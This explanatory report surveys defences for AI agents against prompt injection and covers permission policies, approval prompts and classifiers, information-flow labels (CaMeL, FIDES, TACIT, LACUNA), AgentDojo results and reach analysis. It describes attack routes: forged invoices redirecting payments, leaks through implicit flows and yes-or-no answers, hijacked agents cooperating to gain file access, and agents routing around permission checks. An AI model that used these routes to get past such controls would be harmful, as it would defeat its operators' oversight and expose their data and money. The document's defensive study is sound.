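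CapScope's test compared several kinds of policy on the same tasks. An orchestrating agent delegated running the tests, editing the code and verifying the repair to three separate agents. The injected action took effect in 47 of 75 runs with no restrictions and in 46 with a list of forbidden actions. The list barely helped because it did not include the ordinary project operations that the attacks used. A policy written for the task but shared by all the agents reduced the count to 33. CapScope, which gave each agent its own permissions, reduced it to 3. An agent that read poisoned test output could no longer edit the source code, although the editing agent still could.

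Runs took an average of 316 seconds with CapScope and 145 without restrictions, partly because the model kept trying after it was blocked. The experiment used one model and five small Python projects, so the size of the effect may differ on larger projects.

### What if the model writes a bad rule?

A deterministic check enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a good one. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the rules stops an attacker from influencing those rules, but the model can still write rules that don't fit what the task needs.

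CapScope's permissions also come from a model, which is given only the user's request and the names of the project's files. In two of the seven failed repairs, the model had left out permission to edit the source code. The three successful attacks were caused by a grant that was too generous. According to Bouras and colleagues, this can happen when a grant is wider than the subtask needs, or when injected text influences how the orchestrating agent describes the subtask and therefore which permissions it passes on.

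Progent's solver has a related limit, because it compares a new policy only with the previous one. If the model starts with "pay any supplier up to £5,000", a change to £1,000 narrows the policy and so needs no approval. A rule can also accurately reflect a request that is itself compromised. In one ToolFence experiment, the full set of checks accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

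The firm can reduce the harm by setting the outer limits itself and letting the model only tighten them. Progent supports policies that apply to every task, and ToolFence overwrites the model's effect labels with the operator's. If the bookkeeper fixes the £500 limit and the supplier list, the model cannot produce a rule that allows a £520 payment, though it can still produce one that blocks a legitimate payment or allows an unnecessary one of £480.

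### Acting on a correctly typed result

A predicate can also give the wrong answer because the facts it tests are wrong. In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) consider an agent that proposes to act on a tool result that is correctly typed but might have the wrong source label or be slightly out of date.

In one example, a tool returns a risk score of 0.46, labelled as a credit check, and the agent proposes to approve a transaction. The policy allows approval up to 0.60 for a credit check but only up to 0.52 for a sanctions screen. The label may be wrong, so that the result really comes from a sanctions screen, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below the credit check limit of 0.60. If only the label is wrong, 0.46 is still below the sanctions screen limit of 0.52. If both are wrong, the true score could be as high as 0.56,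 which is above 0.52, and the approval could break the policy.

Delattre and colleagues prove that separate checks on labels and numbers do not guarantee safety when both can be wrong at once. CAGE therefore tests the worst score under every plausible label. It allows the action only if all these tests pass, and otherwise refers it to a person. The firm would face the same problem if it set limits of £500 for established suppliers and £450 for new ones, but took each supplier's status from yesterday's records.

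France's income ceilings for social housing, which vary by zone, are a real example of rules with this structure. Delattre and colleagues tested an open-source implementation of them on generated borderline cases. A check on the record as received approved all 1,773 cases in which a joint error would matter, while CAGE approved none. They selected these cases because such a check would approve them, so the result shows that the two checks can differ, but not how often they do. They also searched for documented cases in deployed agent pipelines and found none.

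The extra caution means CAGE still leaves some decisions to a person. On real card transactions, it cleared 57 per cent of them on its own when it could evaluate the policy directly. Its guarantee also depends on fresh data, because the scores drifted beyond the assumed limit of 0.10 after about ten seconds.

### When the decision is to ask

For the £520 payment, the firm may prefer an approval prompt to a refusal. The person who answers the prompt becomes part of the mediating layer, so the boundary depends on how carefully they read the request.

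Most of the evidence here comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its standard permissions required users to approve every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything automatically.

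A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The difference is consistent with habituation, but tiredness could also explain it. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer or a bookkeeper would.

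Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Running the assistant's scripts in a sandbox also means that nobody has to answer a prompt to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

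Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans.

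These are a company's figures for its own product, and the classifier still missed 11 per cent of commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A classifier also judges only the calls that reach it. Delattre and colleagues cite a stress test in which an agent could make the same change by a route that the permission check did not evaluate.

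A fixed rule can distinguish a £480 payment from a £520 one exactly, so the accounts assistant doesn't need a classifier for that. A classifier is more useful for shell commands, whose effects are hard to capture in a fixed rule. It is best to ask the bookkeeper only about the rare requests that would widen the assistant's permissions. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval. Each approval prompt should show her the normalised supplier and amount, and the harness must ensure that neither changes between her approval and the payment.

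## Can types or an interpreter stop a forbidden action or data flow before it happens?

A check on a single call cannot catch harm that comes from combining two calls. Suppose the firm also lets the accounts assistant read the payroll file and reply to suppliers. Reading the file and emailing the stationer each pass their own check, even if the email contains payroll figures the firm never meant the stationer to see. A predicate on the email tool can examine the message, but nothing in the text shows that a figure came from the payroll file. A sandbox that permits both operations doesn't catch the leak either.

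Information flow control labels each piece of data and passes the label to anything a program produces by copying, combining or summarising that data. The harness can then block any email containing data derived from the payroll file, however many steps lie between reading the file and sending the email.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A secrecy label is either public or secret. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The payroll file is secret and trusted, while a stranger's email might be public and untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

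(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this combination. A summary that draws on both the payroll file and the email is secret and may contain something the stranger planted.

A more detailed secrecy label can list the people who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if the bookkeeper, the auditor and the director may read one document, and the bookkeeper, the auditor and the stationer may read another, only the bookkeeper and the auditor may read a summary of both. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data, and the label on combined data includes everyone on either list.

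Costa and colleagues use these labels in two rules. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are based on trusted data. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read all the data it draws on. The second rule limits what an assistant can leak if an email hijacks it, but doesn't prevent the hijacking.

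These rules are hard to apply to a language model because nobody can say precisely which parts of its context influenced an answer. The cautious approach is to give each answer the combined label of everything in the context. But once the assistant has opened one outside email, everything it proposes is labeled untrusted, and the first rule blocks every payment.

### CaMeL separates planning from reading

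*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which refines an earlier proposal by Willison for using two models. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL, a privileged model, which never reads untrusted data directly, writes a program that calls the tools. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and checks a policy before each sensitive call.

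Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the stationer's latest invoice, which is for £180. An attacker has sent a forged copy that gives the attacker's bank account and tells the assistant to forward the payroll file. The privileged model might write this program:

```python
email   = latest_email(sender="stationer")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
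```

1. The privileged model writes all three lines from the bookkeeper's request, before either model has read the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and records that it came from outside the firm.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. It may believe the planted text, but it has no tools, so it can only return a wrong amount or account. The interpreter gives both values the email's label.
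4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the policy. If the firm requires the account to come from its own supplier records, the interpreter refuses the payment.

The instruction to forward the payroll file fails more simply, because no line of the program sends a file. Garby and colleagues counted how often this alone stops an attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Of 144 pairings of a task with an attack, 97 needed a tool call or file read that the program for the task would never contain. In the other 47, the program could carry out the attack if it received the wrong values, as with the planted account, so stopping those attacks depends on the labels.

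A better program would take the account from the supplier records and only the amount from the email. The genuine invoice would then go through if the policy accepts amounts of up to £500 from outside sources. But a forged invoice could still raise the amount from £180 to £480, and CaMeL would pay the stationer too much.

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. The following program, adapted from a trick that researchers described in the 1970s, reveals whether a secret balance exceeds £10,000:

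```python
low, rich = True, True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when it runs an assignment that depends on a secret. If the balance is £12,000, `low` becomes false and secret. The interpreter therefore skips the next assignment, and `rich` stays true and public. The last line appears to depend only on public data, so the email goes out.

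Another leak comes from the ordinary Python loop that restarts CaMeL's interpreter after a failure, because the labels do not cover that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that changes between attempts could extract the secret one bit at a time. Someone who controls only an email would struggle to exploit either leak, because the model that writes the program doesn't read the email. The leaks matter more if the privileged model misbehaves or the user's request is hostile.

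Garby and colleagues built their own language and interpreter, LLMbda, to close such gaps. They used the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs and untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted outputs. The theorem does not cover effects on whether the program finishes. A program can override the restriction on untrusted inputs with an explicit `endorse` step, which an auditor can find in the code.

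Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, raise practical objections to using CaMeL in large companies. CaMeL trusts the user's request, but a phishing message could persuade an employee to paste in a hostile request. It also controls the tools but not what people read, so a summary of an invoice could repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and the bookkeeper might follow it. Reading ten emails with the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds. Each tool needs its own policy, and a company with hundreds of tools would struggle to keep the policies consistent.

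Tallam and Miller suggest lighter checks for reading open data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own environment, and full checks with multi-factor approval for irreversible or external actions. This would help an assistant that mostly reads calendars more than it would help one that makes payments. Their objections are reasonable, but the evidence is weak. They claim that caching plans and using ordinary parsers can halve the delay, but cite only unpublished internal tests. Their reference for CaMeL leads to a different paper.

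### FIDES and the yes-or-no answer

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the data in memory and shows the model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading the data. A policy can then require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted context while allowing untrusted text in the body.

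When the model has to know what the hidden text contains before it can choose the next step, FIDES lets it ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits. An email could influence which of eight departments the assistant selects, but three bits are too few to spell out an instruction. FIDES records the form of the answer in the answer's label, so a policy can let the model act on a yes or no but not on free text.

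For instance, the assistant could ask whether an email contains an invoice. If so, it could have the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then pass that variable to a tool without seeing the details. Costa and colleagues give a similar example with a meeting request.

An attacker can still choose the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the question is whether the director has approved a payment, a planted sentence can produce a "yes", and that one bit is enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker can also combine answers to convey more information. FIDES gives two combined yes-or-no answers the same label as one, so the label does not show how many were combined, yet 27 are enough to convey an eight-digit account number. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers should therefore restrict which questions the agent may ask and how often.

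### Code that does not compile

CaMeL and FIDES check labels while the agent works. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does much of the checking earlier. The agent writes its actions as Scala 3 code, and the compiler checks the code before any of it runs. A capability here is an ordinary program value, such as an open file or a network connection, that code must hold to cause the corresponding effect. Miller and colleagues use the word in a similar sense.

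The compiler records the capabilities a function uses in the function's type. A function that takes text, returns text and uses no capabilities has the type `String -> String`, and is called pure. If it also writes to a file named `out`, its type is `String ->{out} String`. TACIT puts confidential data in a container called `Classified`, whose `map` method applies a function to the contents but accepts only pure functions. An agent working on the payroll might write:

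```scala
val payroll = readClassified("payroll.csv")
payroll.map(text => text.length)                // compiles
payroll.map(text => { out.write(text); text })  // does not compile
```

The second line measures the length of the file, and the result stays inside a container. The third line would copy the payroll into another file, but the compiler rejects it because the function uses `out`.

If the agent prints the container, it receives only the text `Classified(****)`, while the user's screen shows the contents. If a task requires a model to read the payroll, the program can pass the container to a separate trusted model, which returns its answer in another container.

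All this depends on the agent having no way to make the compiler lose track of a capability. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a subset of the language called safe mode, which forbids:

- unchecked type casts and pattern matches, which let a program treat a value as having a type that the compiler has not confirmed;
- the features in the `caps.unsafe` module;
- the `@unchecked` annotation;
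- runtime reflection, which lets a program find and call code by name while it runs;
- global objects and functions that are not themselves safe, including the global print functions.

Safe mode also requires explicit handling of missing values and capability tracking that covers changes to stored data. Library authors can exempt a module by marking it as safe, but they must then establish its safety themselves. The core type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues still need to prove that safe mode delivers what they promise.

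TACIT still enforces some limits at runtime. The compiler can confirm that code uses a file-system capability only where it should, but the library rejects paths outside the permitted folder only when the code runs. The compiler also can't control a program that the agent launches through a permitted command.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output when the files were in `Classified` containers. Without the containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Most of those leaks happened when users asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone with authority. The test shows that the mechanism works once somebody has marked the right folder as secret, but not whether people mark the right folders.

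Writing Scala had little effect on how well the agents did their work. On simulated airline and retail customer service from τ²-bench, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent without. On τ²-bench, the agents had to retry at most 8 per cent of their code snippets because the compiler rejected them.

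### Scope as a set of permissions

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a paper from the same research group, use the position of a piece of code to determine what it may do. Code can normally use only the names that the surrounding program makes available at that point, which programmers call its lexical scope. In LACUNA, a developer leaves gaps in a program, and a model writes code to fill each gap when the program reaches it. The compiler checks the new code as if the developer had written it there. For the accounts assistant, a developer might write:

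```scala
val total = agent[Int]("add up the invoices")
withPayments { pay =>
  agent[Unit]("pay the stationer's invoice using pay")
}
```

The developer makes the payment capability, `pay`, available only inside the braces. Code that fills the first gap can add up the invoices but cannot pay anyone, even if text in an invoice leads the model to try. Code that fills the second gap can use `pay` but cannot return it to the rest of the program for later use, because the compiler rejects a result that holds it.

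The compiler also accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100, whereas a Python program might have changed the balance before reaching the error. This only helps with errors the compiler can find, so a bank can still refuse the second of two payments after accepting the first.

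Capability tracking is optional in LACUNA. Unless the developer also turns on safe mode, code can still use reflection to reach parts of the program that the compiler did not check, or start another program outside Scala. The developer also has to keep each scope narrow, because if every gap has access to `pay`, the compiler will allow a payment from any of them.

LACUNA affected task performance more than TACIT did. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 per cent with LACUNA and 90.0 per cent with ordinary tool calls. The paper's abstract describes this as "on par", which understates a 14-point difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1 per cent with LACUNA and 33.2 per cent with ordinary tool calls. Gemini's code for the telecom tasks was so unreliable that the compiler rejected 89 per cent of it, which stopped that code from doing harm but also from doing any of the work.

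### The cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on these tasks with GPT-4o, and also tested an ordinary agent with and without label checks. The percentages below show how many tasks were completed when there was no attack.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
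|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The label checks alone stopped the attacks, even for the ordinary agent. Under the same checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, by an average of about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. In banking, FIDES still completed little more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The tested version left out the yes-or-no and fixed-choice answers, so these figures do not measure how well those answers work.

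The zeros need careful interpretation because Costa and colleagues excluded successes that they thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly, including three for FIDES with checks. They also marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a firm labelling its own data would not have a list of the attacks.

Odersky et al. and Zhao et al. compared their systems with the published figures for CaMeL. The completion rates below appear to come from runs under attack, because they fit fractions of the number of attacked runs better than fractions of the number of tasks. Each row covers 949 attacks.

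| System and model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| TACIT, o4-mini | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
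| LACUNA, o4-mini | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

This comparison does not include an undefended agent. For rough reference, *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a completion rate of 63.2 per cent without attacks for undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, across three of the four settings.

Later tests of CaMeL confirm that it stops nearly all attacks, but suggest that it completes fewer tasks than earlier results indicated. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policy checks on, and about twice as many with them off. They also cite a result of 7 out of 21 on Slack tasks. Rival developers produced these figures, and the tests used different models.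 SecureClaw's test also ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have reduced its performance.

AgentDojo's original attacks are also becoming too easy to resist. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a selected set of them failed against every system tested, including an undefended agent, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, which completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and completed 90 per cent of the tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so PromptArmor may have let through only two more attacks than CaMeL. An operator might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for low-stakes work.

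### What still gets through

**Wrong data in a permitted flow.** Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks exploited the same case. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent used `endorse` to mark the contents as trusted, because it could not do the task otherwise. Without that step, LLMbda blocked the attack but also the legitimate version of the task. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their tests and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL aims to stop.

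A type checker has the same limit, because a wrong amount can still have the right type.

**Leaks through control flow and exceptions.** An agent can reveal a secret through its choice of action, even if it never sends the secret itself. For example, an assistant that emails the stationer only when the bank balance is high reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such leaks from FIDES's guarantee, arguing that preventing them would mean barring the agent from almost any publicly visible action once it had read anything secret.

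Tallam and Miller describe a loop that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, so anyone with the site's access log can learn the number by counting the visits. They also describe an exception, an error that interrupts a program, that occurs only when a secret meets some condition, so whether it occurs reveals one bit about the secret. Scala's safe mode permits exceptions because division by zero or a lack of memory can cause them at almost any point. TACIT instead turns an exception into an ordinary failure value, which the program can keep in a `Classified` container. Neither TACIT nor FIDES covers leaks through timing.

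**Plans that depend on untrusted text.** CaMeL's protection is strongest when the privileged model can write the whole program from the user's request. In Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo's tasks, the agent has to see data before it can choose its next action in 5 per cent of workspace tasks, 10 per cent of travel tasks, about 43 per cent of Slack tasks and 44 per cent of banking tasks. When that data is untrusted free text, FIDES must either block the task or let the text into the model's context. If it lets the text in, its policy then blocks most consequential actions.

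A capable model can also defeat the separation while doing what the user asked. When a user told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The file's contents then determined the actions, although the privileged model had never read them. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off, but CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed.

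## What can an agent reach by chaining permitted actions?

A sequence of actions can lead to a result nobody wanted even when a policy permits every step. To find such sequences in advance, an operator must work out what the agent could do over several steps with its current tools and permissions. Romanchuk and Bondar call this the agent's reach, and define it using the eight channels of their model.

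### Counting possible futures

They describe a possible future by its trace, which lists the channels of its external effects in order. If the accounts assistant fetches its mail, saves an invoice and pays the stationer, the trace is (network, shared files, money). The reach from a state s over a horizon of H steps is

Reach_H(s; A) = { τ ∈ C* : |τ| ≤ H, and Pr(τ | s, π, A) > 0 for some π ∈ Π }

C* is the set of all finite sequences of channels, including the empty one. A specifies the policy in force, including the set Π of strategies it permits, the horizon H, and whether the policy may change before then. A trace τ is in the reach if it has at most H entries and some permitted strategy has a chance of producing it.

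An outcome is within an agent's reach even if the chance of it is tiny. A model that samples its output gives some probability to almost any tool call, so reach depends much more on the tools and the permission policy than on how the agent usually behaves. If two assistants hold the same permissions, one that has never misbehaved has essentially the same reach as one that has been hijacked by an email.

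Suppose the firm has not yet let the assistant pay anyone. The assistant can fetch mail over the network channel and write to the shared folder, and both channels are always open. At H = 2 it has 7 traces: the empty trace, two of length one and four of length two. At H = 3, eight traces of length three bring the total to 15. The bookkeeper then installs a payment connector, which adds a third open channel. The assistant's reach grows even before it pays anyone, because it now has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 traces at H = 2 and 40 at H = 3.

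Too short a horizon can hide a danger. If the assistant could install the connector itself, its reach at H = 2 would include the trace (connecting, money) even before anyone had installed the connector. At H = 1, no trace would include money, so the assistant would look unable to pay.

### Structural expansion and policy expansion

Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish structural expansion, such as installing the payment connector, from policy expansion. A policy expansion keeps the same tools, permissions and agents but changes the rules so that the new reach contains every old trace and at least one more. If the connector is already installed but the policy forbids payments, lifting the ban is a policy expansion.

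They want the mediating layer to decide on both kinds. Otherwise an operator could certify the system as compliant while the system's power to act keeps growing, and by the time it sends a payment, that payment would already be permitted.

Romanchuk and Bondar model this reviewing work as a queue. If seven changes a day need review and the bookkeeper can handle five, the backlog grows by two a day without limit. They advise operators to slow the expansions or add reviewers.

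The definitions fit some ordinary changes badly. Removing the payment connector cuts the reach at H = 2 from 13 traces to 7 but still counts as structural expansion. A firm that has just discovered a stolen credential should be able to revoke it without waiting for review. The mediating layer could approve removals automatically and record them.

The policy formula has the opposite fault, because it can miss an increase in what the assistant is allowed to do. If the firm raises its payment limit from £500 to £5,000, the set of traces stays the same because the money channel was already open, so the change is not a policy expansion. The change still counts as structural if the firm stores the limit inside the assistant's permission, because the permission differs. If the limit is a rule in the policy, neither formula counts the change. The firm could split the channel into payments up to £500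 and payments above £500. Raising the limit would then open a fourth channel and increase the reach at H = 2 from 13 traces to 21. But the firm has to choose the dividing line in advance, and a later rise from £5,000 to £50,000 would again not be counted.

The formula also misses policy changes that add some permissions and remove others. Suppose the firm stops the assistant from writing to the shared folder but lets it email suppliers. Neither the old reach nor the new one contains the other, so the change is not an expansion under the formula, even though the assistant can now write to outsiders. Progent requires approval for such a swap, which is safer.

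### Weighing reach by risk

A count of traces treats saving an invoice and paying one alike. Romanchuk and Bondar therefore define a risk-weighted version:

μ_H(s) = sup over π ∈ Π of E_π[ w(e₁) + w(e₂) + … + w(e_H) ]

Here e_t is the external event at step t, and w is a risk weight that the operator assigns. A step without an external event has weight zero. E_π is the average total under strategy π, and sup is the highest average that the permitted strategies can attain or approach.

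If the network and the shared folder each have a weight of 1 and money has a weight of 10, the assistant scores 3 without the connector at H = 3. With the connector, its highest-scoring strategy is to make a payment at every step, for a score of 30. In the paper, growth is the increase divided by the old score (or by 1 if the old score is below 1), which gives (30 − 3) / 3 = 9. An operator would choose a growth threshold above which a change gets closer attention.

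The weights do not solve the problem of the £5,000 limit. They apply to whole channels, so a £5 payment counts as much as a £5,000 one. The growth score also compares the two states under one fixed policy, so a change that affects only the policy scores zero.

Calculating μ means finding the worst permitted strategy, and Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that this may be intractable. As a rough substitute, they suggest drawing a graph of the agents, tools and outside parties, with an arrow wherever one can pass authority or messages to another. The operator then adds up everything reachable within a fixed number of arrows:

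score = Σ (risk weight × trust factor × remaining validity)

The last two factors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant can also send work to a payroll assistant, which can use the payroll system, and the payment credential has half its life left. With invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

| Reachable item | Arrows away | Risk weight | Trust factor | Remaining validity | Contribution |
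|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared folder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment connector | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Payroll assistant | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Payroll system | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

The score is 8 within one arrow and 12 within two. A program can compute it quickly even for a large graph, and the jump from 8 to 12 draws attention to the indirect route into payroll. However, the trust factor is questionable because it reduces the contribution of anything the firm reaches indirectly or controls weakly, and a weakly controlled system may well be more dangerous. The sum also doesn't account for order or repetition, so one payment and fifty payments get the same score. Romanchuk and Bondar offer the score only as a diagnostic and claim no guarantee for it.

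### The classical safety question

In the 1970s, computer scientists were already studying how authority could spread. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a subject could ever acquire a right it does not have. Romanchuk and Bondar therefore draw too sharp a contrast between their approach and capability security, which they describe as concerned with who holds which authority now.

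Their model starts from Lampson's access matrix and adds a finite list of commands for changing it. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give anyone the right to read it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could enter that right into a cell that lacks it.

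Almost any useful system is unsafe in this sense, because people share things on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether the system is safe. The bookkeeper can always give someone permission to pay strangers, but the firm wants to know whether the assistant could get that permission without her.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

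1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that stands for the machine's current state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones.
4. When the machine runs past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

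The right that stands for the final state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will. The tape can grow because commands can create subjects, and an agent that can start other agents has a similar power.

It can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which every command performs a single operation, although they considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Safety is also decidable for systems whose commands create nothing, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

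Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the original paper. Its proof for single-operation systems wrongly ignored commands that delete rights, and its argument connecting two versions of the safety question was also flawed. They repaired the analysis, and the undecidability result stands. They also criticise the paper's definition of a leak, under which a right leaks whenever it is added to a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. If the bookkeeper suspends the assistant's payment right on Friday and restores it on Monday, the right has leaked. Tripunitara and Li prefer to compare the cell with its starting state. They prove that it is also undecidable whether a given subject can get a given right over a given object, which is the version of the question closest to the firm's concern.

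### Take-grant, where the answer is quick

The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* discusses this result alongside a system from the same year in which a program can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) presented that system in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, after observing that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways. Lipton and Snyder (1977) followed it with a journal paper, *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

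The system, called take-grant, is a graph. An arrow from one vertex to another carries the rights that the first holds over the second. Subjects are active and objects are passive. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the four rules for changing the graph:

- **Take:** a subject with a take right over something can copy any right it holds.
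- **Grant:** a subject with a grant right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new vertex and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

These rules have consequences that are easy to miss. Suppose a payroll assistant can read the payroll file and has a take right over the accounts assistant. The firm might think that authority flows only towards the payroll assistant. If both assistants cooperate, perhaps because both have read the same malicious email, the accounts assistant can gain access to the file in four steps:

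1. The accounts assistant creates a new folder and holds take and grant rights over it.
2. The payroll assistant uses its take right to copy the grant right over the folder.
3. The payroll assistant grants the folder the right to read the payroll file.
4. The accounts assistant takes that right from the folder.

Between two cooperating subjects, a take or grant arrow therefore works in both directions. Answering the safety question means searching for a suitable path between the assistant and somebody who already holds the right. Bishop gives the exact conditions for such a path, which are stricter where it runs through passive objects. A program can check them in time proportional to the size of the starting graph, even if subjects may create any number of new vertices.

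The speed comes from the simplicity of the rules. A take-grant graph can show that the assistant might gain access to the bank account, but it cannot express a £500 limit or a restriction to known suppliers. Bishop also needs separate rules for information, because the payroll assistant could show somebody the figures without passing on any right to the file.

### How a horizon makes the question answerable

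An operator who needs richer rules can instead check what agents can reach within a limited number of steps, H. This requires a model with finitely many possible actions and results at each step. There are then finitely many sequences of at most H steps, so a program can examine them all and stop, even if agents can create other agents along the way. If one step can run an arbitrary program, determining what that step does may already be undecidable.

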